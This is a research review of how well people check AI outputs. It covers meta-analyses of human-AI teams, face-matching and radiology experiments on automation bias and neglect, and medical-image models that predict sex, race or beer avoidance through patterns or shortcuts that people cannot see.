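Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compiled the largest collection of relevant evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, though they were studying when people and AI do better together than either does alone. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Every experiment had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human oversight.

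They measured results in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

On average, the teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The teams did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

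Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference. Teams lost accuracy when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though this gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. These factors explain only part of the large variation between experiments.

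Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with three experiments from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Their suggestion is close to the claim that people oversee AI better on tasks they can do.

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people online. Each person classified 30 items in one of three tasks: naming birds, spotting fake hotel reviews, or labelling satellite images. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 22 of them right, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Most of the errors were in two groups of five items. The AI got only two items right in one group and one in the other.

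| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Labelling satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change from people alone |

The bird and review results fit well with the claim that people oversee AI better on tasks they can do themselves. People who could name the birds improved on the AI's answers, while people who could hardly recognise a fake review made the AI's answers about reviews worse.

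But the team figures of 90% and 69% match the results for participants who saw more than the AI's answers. When an item came from one of the two difficult groups, they also saw a message about how often the AI failed on similar items. People who saw only the AI's answers did not score significantly higher than people working alone on either task. The bird result therefore doesn't show that people who know birds can tell on their own when to distrust the AI.

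The results for red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the AI usually confused, suggest the opposite. People working alone and people who had seen the warning could tell the two apart fairly well, but those who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse. Although they belonged to a population that could do the task, they accepted wrong answers they would probably have avoided on their own.

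The satellite image task had the reverse problem. Cabrera and colleagues write that participants found and corrected the AI's errors without any warning. The team still did not do significantly better than people alone, because people were already right about 90% of the time. Looking only at the team's gain would have missed how well the participants checked the AI.

### How far the meta-analysis supports the claim

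The meta-analysis compares people with the AI, whereas the claim is about whether people can do the task at all. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time counts as the weaker partner if the AI is right 95% of the time, while a person who is right 55% of the time counts as the stronger partner if the AI is right 52% of the time. Results from tasks that people do well can therefore appear in either group.

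Very few of the experiments are likely to involve superhuman pattern-finding. The meta-analysis included only studies that reported how well people did alone, and researchers have little reason to run that test when they know people can only guess. So the loss where AI was better than people probably comes mostly from tasks that people can do but AI does better.

Team accuracy is also a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In the hotel review experiment, the team was about 4 points less accurate than the AI. By the formula, this would happen if people caught no errors and accepted 94% of the AI's right answers, or if they caught half the errors and accepted 76% of the right answers.

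Part of the pattern comes from the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with whichever partner did better alone, so the baseline switches from people to the AI once the AI outperforms them. The table below assumes that people always score 80% alone and check equally well, with an acceptance rate of 95% and an error detection rate of 60%.

| AI alone | Team | Compared with the better partner | Compared with people alone |
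|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | +4.5 points | +4.5 points |
| 95% | 93.25% | −1.75 points | +13.25 points |

The team goes from a gain to a loss even though people are no better or worse at doing the task or checking the AI. The real experiments also resemble this example in that the pattern reverses when teams are always compared with people alone. By that measure, teams gained more where the AI was better (*g* = 0.74) than where people were better (*g* = 0.46).

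For oversight, it is more useful to compare results with those of the AI alone, because this measures what the human check adds. By that measure, people still improve the results of weak systems and worsen those of strong ones. But weak systems also make more errors for people to correct, so only a comparison of equally accurate systems could show that people check better when they are better at the task. Without acceptance and error detection rates for each experiment, nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.46 and −0.54 reflects checking ability.

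The positive result shows that people had some ability to tell when the AI was right. If they had followed it on a random selection of cases, the team's accuracy would have been between the two partners' scores instead of exceeding both. The negative result doesn't show that this ability was missing, because the checkers in the table have it and still lose accuracy with the stronger system.

A loss can also occur because the person and the AI had no accuracy to gain by working together. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explain that a pair can beat both partners only if the gap in their accuracy isn't too large and they don't make too many of the same mistakes. They suggest statistically combining the independent answers of people and AI, then comparing the result with what people achieve when they decide for themselves how to use the AI's answers.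 If only the statistical combination beats both partners, people had useful information but relied on the AI in the wrong cases.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice. Only 10 studies gave feedback on whether an answer was right.

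Teams in those 10 studies slightly outperformed their better partner (*g* = 0.12), while teams in the others did worse (*g* = −0.17). Both true effects could be zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The contrast is clearer among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, where *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, the positive figure is based on only 24 effect sizes. No study varied the feedback alone, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

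If feedback does help, it matters for the claim because people can then learn about an AI's errors without doing the task. According to Steyvers and Kumar, people without feedback can also adjust how much they rely on an AI by watching what it does on cases where they are sure of the answer. A birdwatcher who sees the AI mislabel an obvious robin will trust it less on the next bird. An ophthalmologist has no obvious cases when the question is a patient's sex, but patient records could show her where the system was wrong.

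Experiments without feedback may therefore exaggerate the advantage of people who can do the task. A fair comparison should give the same feedback to checkers who can do the task and those who can't. Even then, checkers can learn to spot errors only if the errors share a visible feature, such as occurring on blurred photographs. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to follow the better partner only when they had informative signals.

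### Face matching

Face matching is a yes-or-no task that people do well and AI does better, and border officers already do it with AI. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the answers of a simulated system that they knew was 95% accurate.

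The AI's errors were always on the same four pairs. Each participant saw two of these pairs alone and the other two with the AI's wrong answer, so doing and checking can be compared on the same material. The rates for pairs that the AI got right can be calculated from the overall scores.

| | Working alone | Shown the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on pairs the AI got right | About 82% | About 93% |
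| Correct on pairs the AI got wrong | 78% | 56% |
| Correct on all pairs | 82.2% | 91.3% |

In the right-hand column, the first row is the acceptance rate and the second is the error detection rate. People could solve 78% of the pairs the AI got wrong, but they corrected only 56% after seeing its answer. Their discriminability fell only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.6. The AI's answer mainly made them more willing to agree with it, which helped on the 95% of pairs where it was right.

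The result was still 3.7 points below the AI alone. These participants were about 8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but improving a 95% accurate system requires a ratio above 19. By the formula, they would have improved only systems less than about 89% accurate.

The averages don't show how differently people checked the AI's answers. Among the 37 people who scored exactly 95% with the AI's help, eight accepted every answer it gave, including its two errors. Another eight corrected both errors but overturned two right answers.

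The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved their accuracy more than the 30 who didn't, but they corrected 53% of its errors, while the others corrected about 67%. A manager who chose the checkers whose accuracy improved most might therefore choose people who miss more of the system's errors.

Hua and colleagues recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's. People's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the AI's answers, still well below the AI's 92.3%. Their accuracy fell on the pairs the AI got wrong, because they gave up right answers for wrong ones. They switched to the AI's wrong answer on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had felt certain. This gives some support to the claim that ability at a task predicts ability to oversee AI doing it, since people who are good at a task will feel certain of more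 right answers.

In both studies the researchers created at least some of the AI's errors, choosing pairs that were difficult for the underlying algorithm. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the real errors of an algorithm that was about 93% accurate, and found similar results in three experiments. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the AI alone. In the two experiments for which the paper gives the difference, people were 19 and 29 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, although part of that may be because the pairs it got wrong were harder. Showing people the algorithm's similarity rating for the two faces raised overall accuracy by about one point but did not help them catch its errors.

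These experiments also give early evidence on whether people who do a task better are better at checking an AI's work on it. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher alone tended to score higher with the AI, but the correlation was only 0.37. The 74 people who at least equalled the AI's accuracy when they had its help had averaged 85.7% alone, compared with 79.2% for the rest. But among those 74, people who reached 100% had been hardly any better alone than people who reached 95%. Accuracy with the AI's help is an imperfect measure of checking, and two AI errors per person are too few to measure how well each person detects errors.

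Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public. Selecting people by job title wouldn't necessarily change much, because earlier studies found that passport officers, even with long experience, are not reliably better than other people at matching unfamiliar faces.

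## When people can do the task: radiologists checking AI readings

Training clearly improves how well radiologists read images, so they offer a better test than passport officers of whether people who do a task well also catch more of an AI's errors on it. But most researchers have compared radiologists by experience, which is only a rough guide to how well each one reads.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

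In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The system's suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

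| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, a correct rating meant agreeing with it, so the middle column is the acceptance rate, which hardly varies between the groups. The right-hand column is a minimum for the error detection rate, because it leaves out any cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, corrected more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones without rejecting more of the right suggestions.

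The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. If they rejected no other wrong suggestions, rejecting one suggestion in five at random would have worked about as well.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. Psychologists call following a machine's suggestion against the available evidence *automation bias*. But a hospital can't use these figures to predict how many errors its own radiologists will miss. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might take more care in clinical work, or they might miss a larger share of errors because errors are rarer.

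Some of the drop could also come from the mammograms themselves, because Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than to unaided readings. An experiment with chest X-rays shows how misleading it can be to compare right suggestions with wrong ones. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnose X-rays with and without the answers of an AI system that was wrong on a third of the images.

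| | Physicians alone | Physicians shown the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on X-rays the AI got right | 45% | 64% |
| Correct on X-rays the AI got wrong | 24% | 27% |

The physicians did just as badly without the AI on the X-rays it got wrong, so the right-hand column alone does not show that its errors misled them. Each physician read only three X-rays with each kind of help, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Difficulty is less likely to explain the result in the mammogram experiment, because the wrong suggestions did not come from a real system failing on hard images.

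*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 trainee radiologists, rules out difficulty as an explanation. It used two versions of 15 breast imaging cases. One version included an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed with expert opinion, and the other included an estimate that differed from expert opinion by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each trainee saw one version of each case and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

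Trainees in their first three years recommended the right step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. On the cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. More advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% when the estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong. The early trainees trusted the wrong estimates slightly less than the right ones (a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4), but they often acted on the wrong ones anyway.

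These cases were written reports, not images. If a report describes an irregular mass and the AI puts the risk of cancer at 10%, the report already contains the evidence against the AI's estimate, and the trainee only has to know what it means. That may be why the advanced trainees resisted nearly all the wrong estimates, while far more experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions about mammograms.

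Experience also helped radiologists resist real errors made by a commercial AI product. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The table shows how often the radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at these spots.

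| Radiologists (three in each group) | Without the AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the trainees were as sure about these spots as the neuroradiologists. When they saw its false alarms, they became doubtful and recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Although the two groups judged these spots equally well without the AI, they differed greatly in how well they checked its claims.

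One possible reason is that a reader can pass over a loop in a vessel without knowing what it is, but needs a reason to dismiss it once the AI has marked it as an aneurysm. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of such loops can recognize one and dismiss it. But with three people in each group, one unusual reader could change the result. The AI also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

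Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Recognising a false alarm does little for a patient if the radiologist orders the extra scan anyway.

### Experience, skill and the benefit of AI help

A much larger study seems to suggest the opposite. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings by 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of each of 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without AI help. Each radiologist's error was the distance between their estimate and the reference standard, on a scale from 0 to 100.

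AI help made some radiologists more accurate and others less. The half who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to try to predict who would benefit. The group they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09, so these factors didn't usefully predict who would benefit.

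Experience might be a poor measure of skill, but a direct measure, each radiologist's error without AI, did not reliably predict the benefit either.

When Yu and colleagues first measured skill and benefit, they used the same X-rays for both, which made weaker radiologists falsely appear to gain much more from AI help. A radiologist who has bad luck on a few X-rays will look weak, and will probably do better the next time she reads them, with or without AI. The pattern lost its statistical significance when the researchers measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another.

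The benefit of AI help depends on how much a radiologist gains when the AI is right, as well as on how well they catch its errors, so the benefit alone can't show whether skilled radiologists are better at catching errors. In the invented example below, two radiologists read 100 X-rays with an AI that is right on 90 of them.

| | Weaker reader alone | Weaker reader with AI | Stronger reader alone | Stronger reader with AI |
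|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right (90) | 72 | 81 | 81 | 87 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (10) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Correct in total | 78 | 83 | 89 | 94 |

Both readers gain five correct readings, although the stronger reader catches seven of the AI's ten errors and the weaker reader catches only two. The stronger reader loses less when the AI is wrong, but she already knew more of the answers, so the AI's correct readings help her less.

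Yu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the smaller experiments, which looked at wrong suggestions separately. The participants also differed, since Yu and colleagues studied professional radiologists, while the biggest differences in the aneurysm and breast imaging studies were between early trainees and more senior readers. Basic training may matter more than extra years of practice, although the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment corrected more errors than the moderately experienced ones.

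Radiologists who read more accurately alone also read more accurately with the AI, overall and for most of the individual findings. A hospital that wants the most accurate final readings should therefore choose its best readers, even though it can't tell in advance which of them the AI will help.

The size of the AI's errors mattered much more than the radiologists' backgrounds. The AI's help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, but increased their error by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. Only 371 readings involved AI errors that large, compared with more than 176,000 where the AI was within 20 points. The averages don't show whether better radiologists were misled less by these large errors.

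### Cancers the AI doesn't mark

A radiologist knows which spot to check when an AI marks a harmless one, but if the AI misses a cancer, she has to find it herself. She may also search less carefully because the AI has marked nothing.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the readers could find most of these cancers on their own, and with the AI they missed nearly half of those they could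 have found.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a smaller loss in a larger set of mammograms. Three radiologists, each with more than five years' experience in breast imaging, read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With the AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found without it.

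| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 379) | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women cleared (of 379) | 255 | 326 |

The radiologists' discriminability, their ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.75, as calculated here from sensitivity and specificity. But the main change was that they became less willing to raise an alarm, so 71 healthy women were spared a recall and 23 women with cancer were not diagnosed. The AI's developers and users can shift this balance by changing the score above which the system flags an image. The researchers used a threshold that suited ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer than in this study.

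The radiologists mostly changed their minds about cases they had found doubtful. They withdrew 30% to 48% of the alarms they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, at most 10% of those rated 4 and almost none of those rated 5. Between 61% and 70% of the withdrawals at level 3 were correct. People in the face-matching experiments also gave up guesses much more readily than answers they felt certain of. A more skilled reader is likely to have fewer doubtful cases, and so fewer correct answers that a wrong suggestion can easily change.

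The results of Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray study don't fit this pattern neatly, because AI probabilities that were too high generally did more harm than probabilities that were too low by the same amount. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The chest radiologists had to give a probability for each finding regardless of the AI's output, while someone reading a screening mammogram has to notice a small abnormality before judging it.

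### Giving good advice too little weight

Radiologists also make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to good advice. Yu and colleagues' data came from a larger experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

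This happened even though the radiologists had something to add. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's unaided judgement and the AI's would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Giving radiologists the patient's history, which the AI did not have, also reduced their error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model uses *odds*, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form it is

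log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For the ideal reader, the weights *b* and *d* are both 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist underweights the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is equally likely to be present or absent, so her odds are 1 to 1, and the AI's output is four times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. Her odds should become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If *b* is only 0.5, she multiplies her odds by 2 instead of 4 and ends up at 67%, which is too small an update.

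Agarwal and colleagues found this underweighting, and also found that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's judgement as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a shadow and put the odds at 4 to 1, and the AI has reacted to the same shadow with the same strength. If the AI's output contains nothing new, her odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying 4 by 4 to get 16 to 1, or 94%.

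The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, explains how AI help can make a reading worse, because it can lead a radiologist to adjust her estimate too far. If she only underweighted the AI, she would never do so, and its help couldn't harm her decisions. In the experiment, the AI's help improved readings when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

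The exact explanation for the radiologists' mistakes depends on the model used to describe how people respond to advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 members of the public to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, with advice from an AI. Two other models described the participants' responses better than one of the type that Agarwal and colleagues used. The participants were told only which answer was more likely, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities, so the result may not carry over. It also doesn't affect the finding that the radiologists failed to benefit from an AI that outperformed most of them.

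Underweighting and automation bias can occur in the same person. A radiologist may follow a wrong suggestion on one image and dismiss a right one on the next because she has no way to tell which suggestions are right. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol also called for separate roles for radiologists and AI in an editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

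### Hospitals and screening programmes

The readings in these experiments did not affect patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, instead studied radiologists at work in a large hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They had the AI's predictions for almost 54,000 scans. The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones.

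The radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from their patients' cases that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which happened. Their checking improved if most of the additional findings they accepted were real clots, and got worse if most were false alarms.

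Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, but experience did not explain the difference. Radiologists with more than 20 years of experience agreed with 81% of the positive findings, and those with 6 to 10 years agreed with 87%, a gap that could be due to chance. But radiologists who agree with the AI equally often may not be equally good at checking it. Two radiologists may each reject 15 findings out of 100, one rejecting mostly false alarms and the other mostly real clots.

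Follow-up scans are a partial check on which reading was right. Of the patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect and who had another scan within 30 days, 54% were clear according to both. This doesn't show that the radiologists were usually wrong to overrule the AI, because doctors treat these patients with blood thinners, and a clot that was there on the first scan may have gone by the second. Even when both had found a clot at first, both found one again in only 36% of the follow-up scans.

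The results for positive findings that radiologists dismissed are more worrying. In 31% of the follow-up scans, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot. The published percentages and test statistics imply that this was 8 of 26 patients, whereas radiologists dismissed more than 900 positive findings in total. Doctors probably ordered second scans for patients who were still unwell, so these 26 are unlikely to be typical, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. The eight cases are a reason to investigate dismissed findings, but we can't use them to estimate how often radiologists were wrong to dismiss one.

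The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial found no sign that automation bias outweighed the AI's benefits in this programme. An AI that misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still improve screening if it is right often enough.

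These totals don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or how often they dismissed a cancer it had flagged. A dismissed cancer might later be counted among the interval cancers, along with cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists had noticed. To count the dismissed ones, researchers would have to check whether the AI had marked the site of each interval cancer on the original mammogram.

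### What the ability to read images adds

Radiologists who can read an image themselves have evidence independent of the AI, which gives them a chance of catching its errors. The experiments with wrong AI suggestions support the claim that people who are better at a task are better at checking AI on it, at least when early trainees are compared with senior readers. They provide weaker evidence on whether one qualified radiologist will check better than another, and no evidence on whether radiologists would be worse at checking AI on a task they couldn't do at all.

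A radiologist who can find an abnormality on her own may still miss it when she reads with an AI. If a hospital had tested the British screening readers only without the AI, it would have expected them to catch far more of the AI's misses than they did.

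## When people cannot do the task: predictions from medical images

An ophthalmologist who doubts an AI system's answer about a patient's sex cannot check it by reading the image herself. To judge the answer, she has to rely on other patients' records or on other tests on the same patient.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained models on retinal photographs from 284,335 people. They were mainly interested in the risk of heart disease, but one of the models could also tell men from women, with an AUC of 0.97 on each of two test sets. One set came from UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers, and the other from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The training photographs came from other people in the same two sources, so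 neither test shows how well the model would do on photographs from elsewhere.

Korot and colleagues also trained their model on UK Biobank photographs, but added a second test on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital. The hospital used a different camera and had many more patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

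| Photographs | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1,287 | 86.5% |
| UK Biobank, too poor for specialists to grade | 714 | 77.0% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

Nearly all of the drop in performance came from eyes with disease at the fovea. The model did almost as well as before on the other eyes, so the new hospital and camera seem to have mattered little.

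An ophthalmologist can see that a fovea is damaged. But she couldn't have known from one photograph that the damage made the AI's prediction of the patient's sex less reliable, because nobody knew how the fovea might look different in men and women. Researchers had to compare error rates across many patients to find out. More tests on UK Biobank volunteers would probably not have revealed the problem, because most of them were healthy.

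Knowing this gives her a reason to doubt some answers. If she rejected every answer about a diseased fovea at Moorfields, she would catch 33 of the model's 54 errors (61%) and accept 123 of its 198 right answers (62%). She would be a weak checker, but better than one who guesses. Most of the answers she rejected would be right, so she shouldn't change them from "male" to "female", but she could reasonably decline to use them.

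The more obvious objection to a prediction, that the photograph is blurred, is also weaker than it seems, because the model was right on 77% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, found a more useful visible sign of whether a prediction is reliable. They distinguish AI that substitutes for experts from AI that finds patterns people can't see, and they tested the second kind on patients of a university eye hospital in Bern, including patients with any disease and photographs of any quality. Their model predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.80. They then sorted 260 of its predictions by hand, according to what the photograph showed. When it clearly showed both the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the area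 around the fovea, the model was right 145 times out of 206. When it showed neither, the model was right 25 times out of 54, no better than guessing. A technician who can't tell a man's retina from a woman's could learn in minutes to discard the photographs that show neither.

### Race from X-rays

Researchers know roughly where in the photograph the information about sex is, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, could not establish even roughly where the information about race is. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. On X-rays from datasets the models had not trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

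The researchers listed things that differ on average between racial groups and might show up in an image. They tested whether they could predict race from a suspected cause alone, and whether the image model got worse when they held the cause fixed or removed it from the image.

| Suspected explanation | Race predicted from it alone (AUC) | Image model with it held fixed or removed (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
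| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95, in patients with no disease finding |
| Bone density | – | 0.945 and 0.960 for Black patients, in two datasets |
| Breast density | 0.54, or 0.61 with age | – |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

A factor that gives an AUC of 0.55 by itself can't explain how a model reaches 0.95. If the model had depended on that factor, holding it fixed should have made the model's predictions much worse.

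Gichoya and colleagues also looked for traces left by the equipment. Models trained on X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of machine still predicted race well, so differences between hospitals or machines can't be the main explanation. The information also wasn't confined to one place, such as a label in a corner. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The models still worked when the researchers filtered out the fine detail and left only coarse shapes, and when they filtered out the coarse shapes and left an image in which people could not make out any anatomy. Even when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were better than chance.

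These tests leave the result unexplained, but they don't show that the models use some unknown feature of the body. The researchers could test only the causes they thought of and had data on, and they accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. They also report that the model in an earlier study of 1,296 patients reached an AUC of only 0.66, which they suggest may be due to how it was trained.

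They worry mainly about what the finding could mean for other systems. A model that detects disease might also detect a patient's race and use it in the diagnosis, and a radiologist who can't see race in the X-ray would not notice.

### Beer and refried beans

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, deliberately trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which X-rays should not reveal (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

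The beer model's AUC is slightly higher than those Poplin and colleagues reached for smoking (0.71) and for heart attacks and similar events within five years (0.70). The size of an AUC therefore does not show whether a model has found something real.

The Dartmouth researchers concluded that their models had used *shortcuts*, features that predict the answer in the data but are unrelated to the intended question. In an earlier study of the same X-rays, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a model that could identify the clinic an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy. The clinics differed in their patients and in those patients' outcomes.

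An invented example shows how well a model can score this way. Suppose two clinics each have 500 patients, and 40% of patients avoid beer at the first but only 10% at the second. A model that recognises the clinic, and gives everyone at the first a high score and everyone at the second a low one, has an AUC of 0.70, even though its scores don't separate patients who avoid beer from those who don't within either clinic.

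Removing a shortcut may not solve the problem. When the researchers corrected for the clinic or the maker of the X-ray machine, the models picked up other patterns instead. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Shortcuts also occur on tasks that people can do. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) describes models from the COVID-19 pandemic that were meant to find lung disease on chest X-rays but relied instead on the typeface of a hospital's labels, on chest drains, or on whether the patient was lying down. A radiologist can notice that the lungs look clear when such a model reports disease. But when a model predicts from a knee X-ray that someone avoids beer, nobody can check the prediction by looking at the knee.

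### Telling a signal from a shortcut

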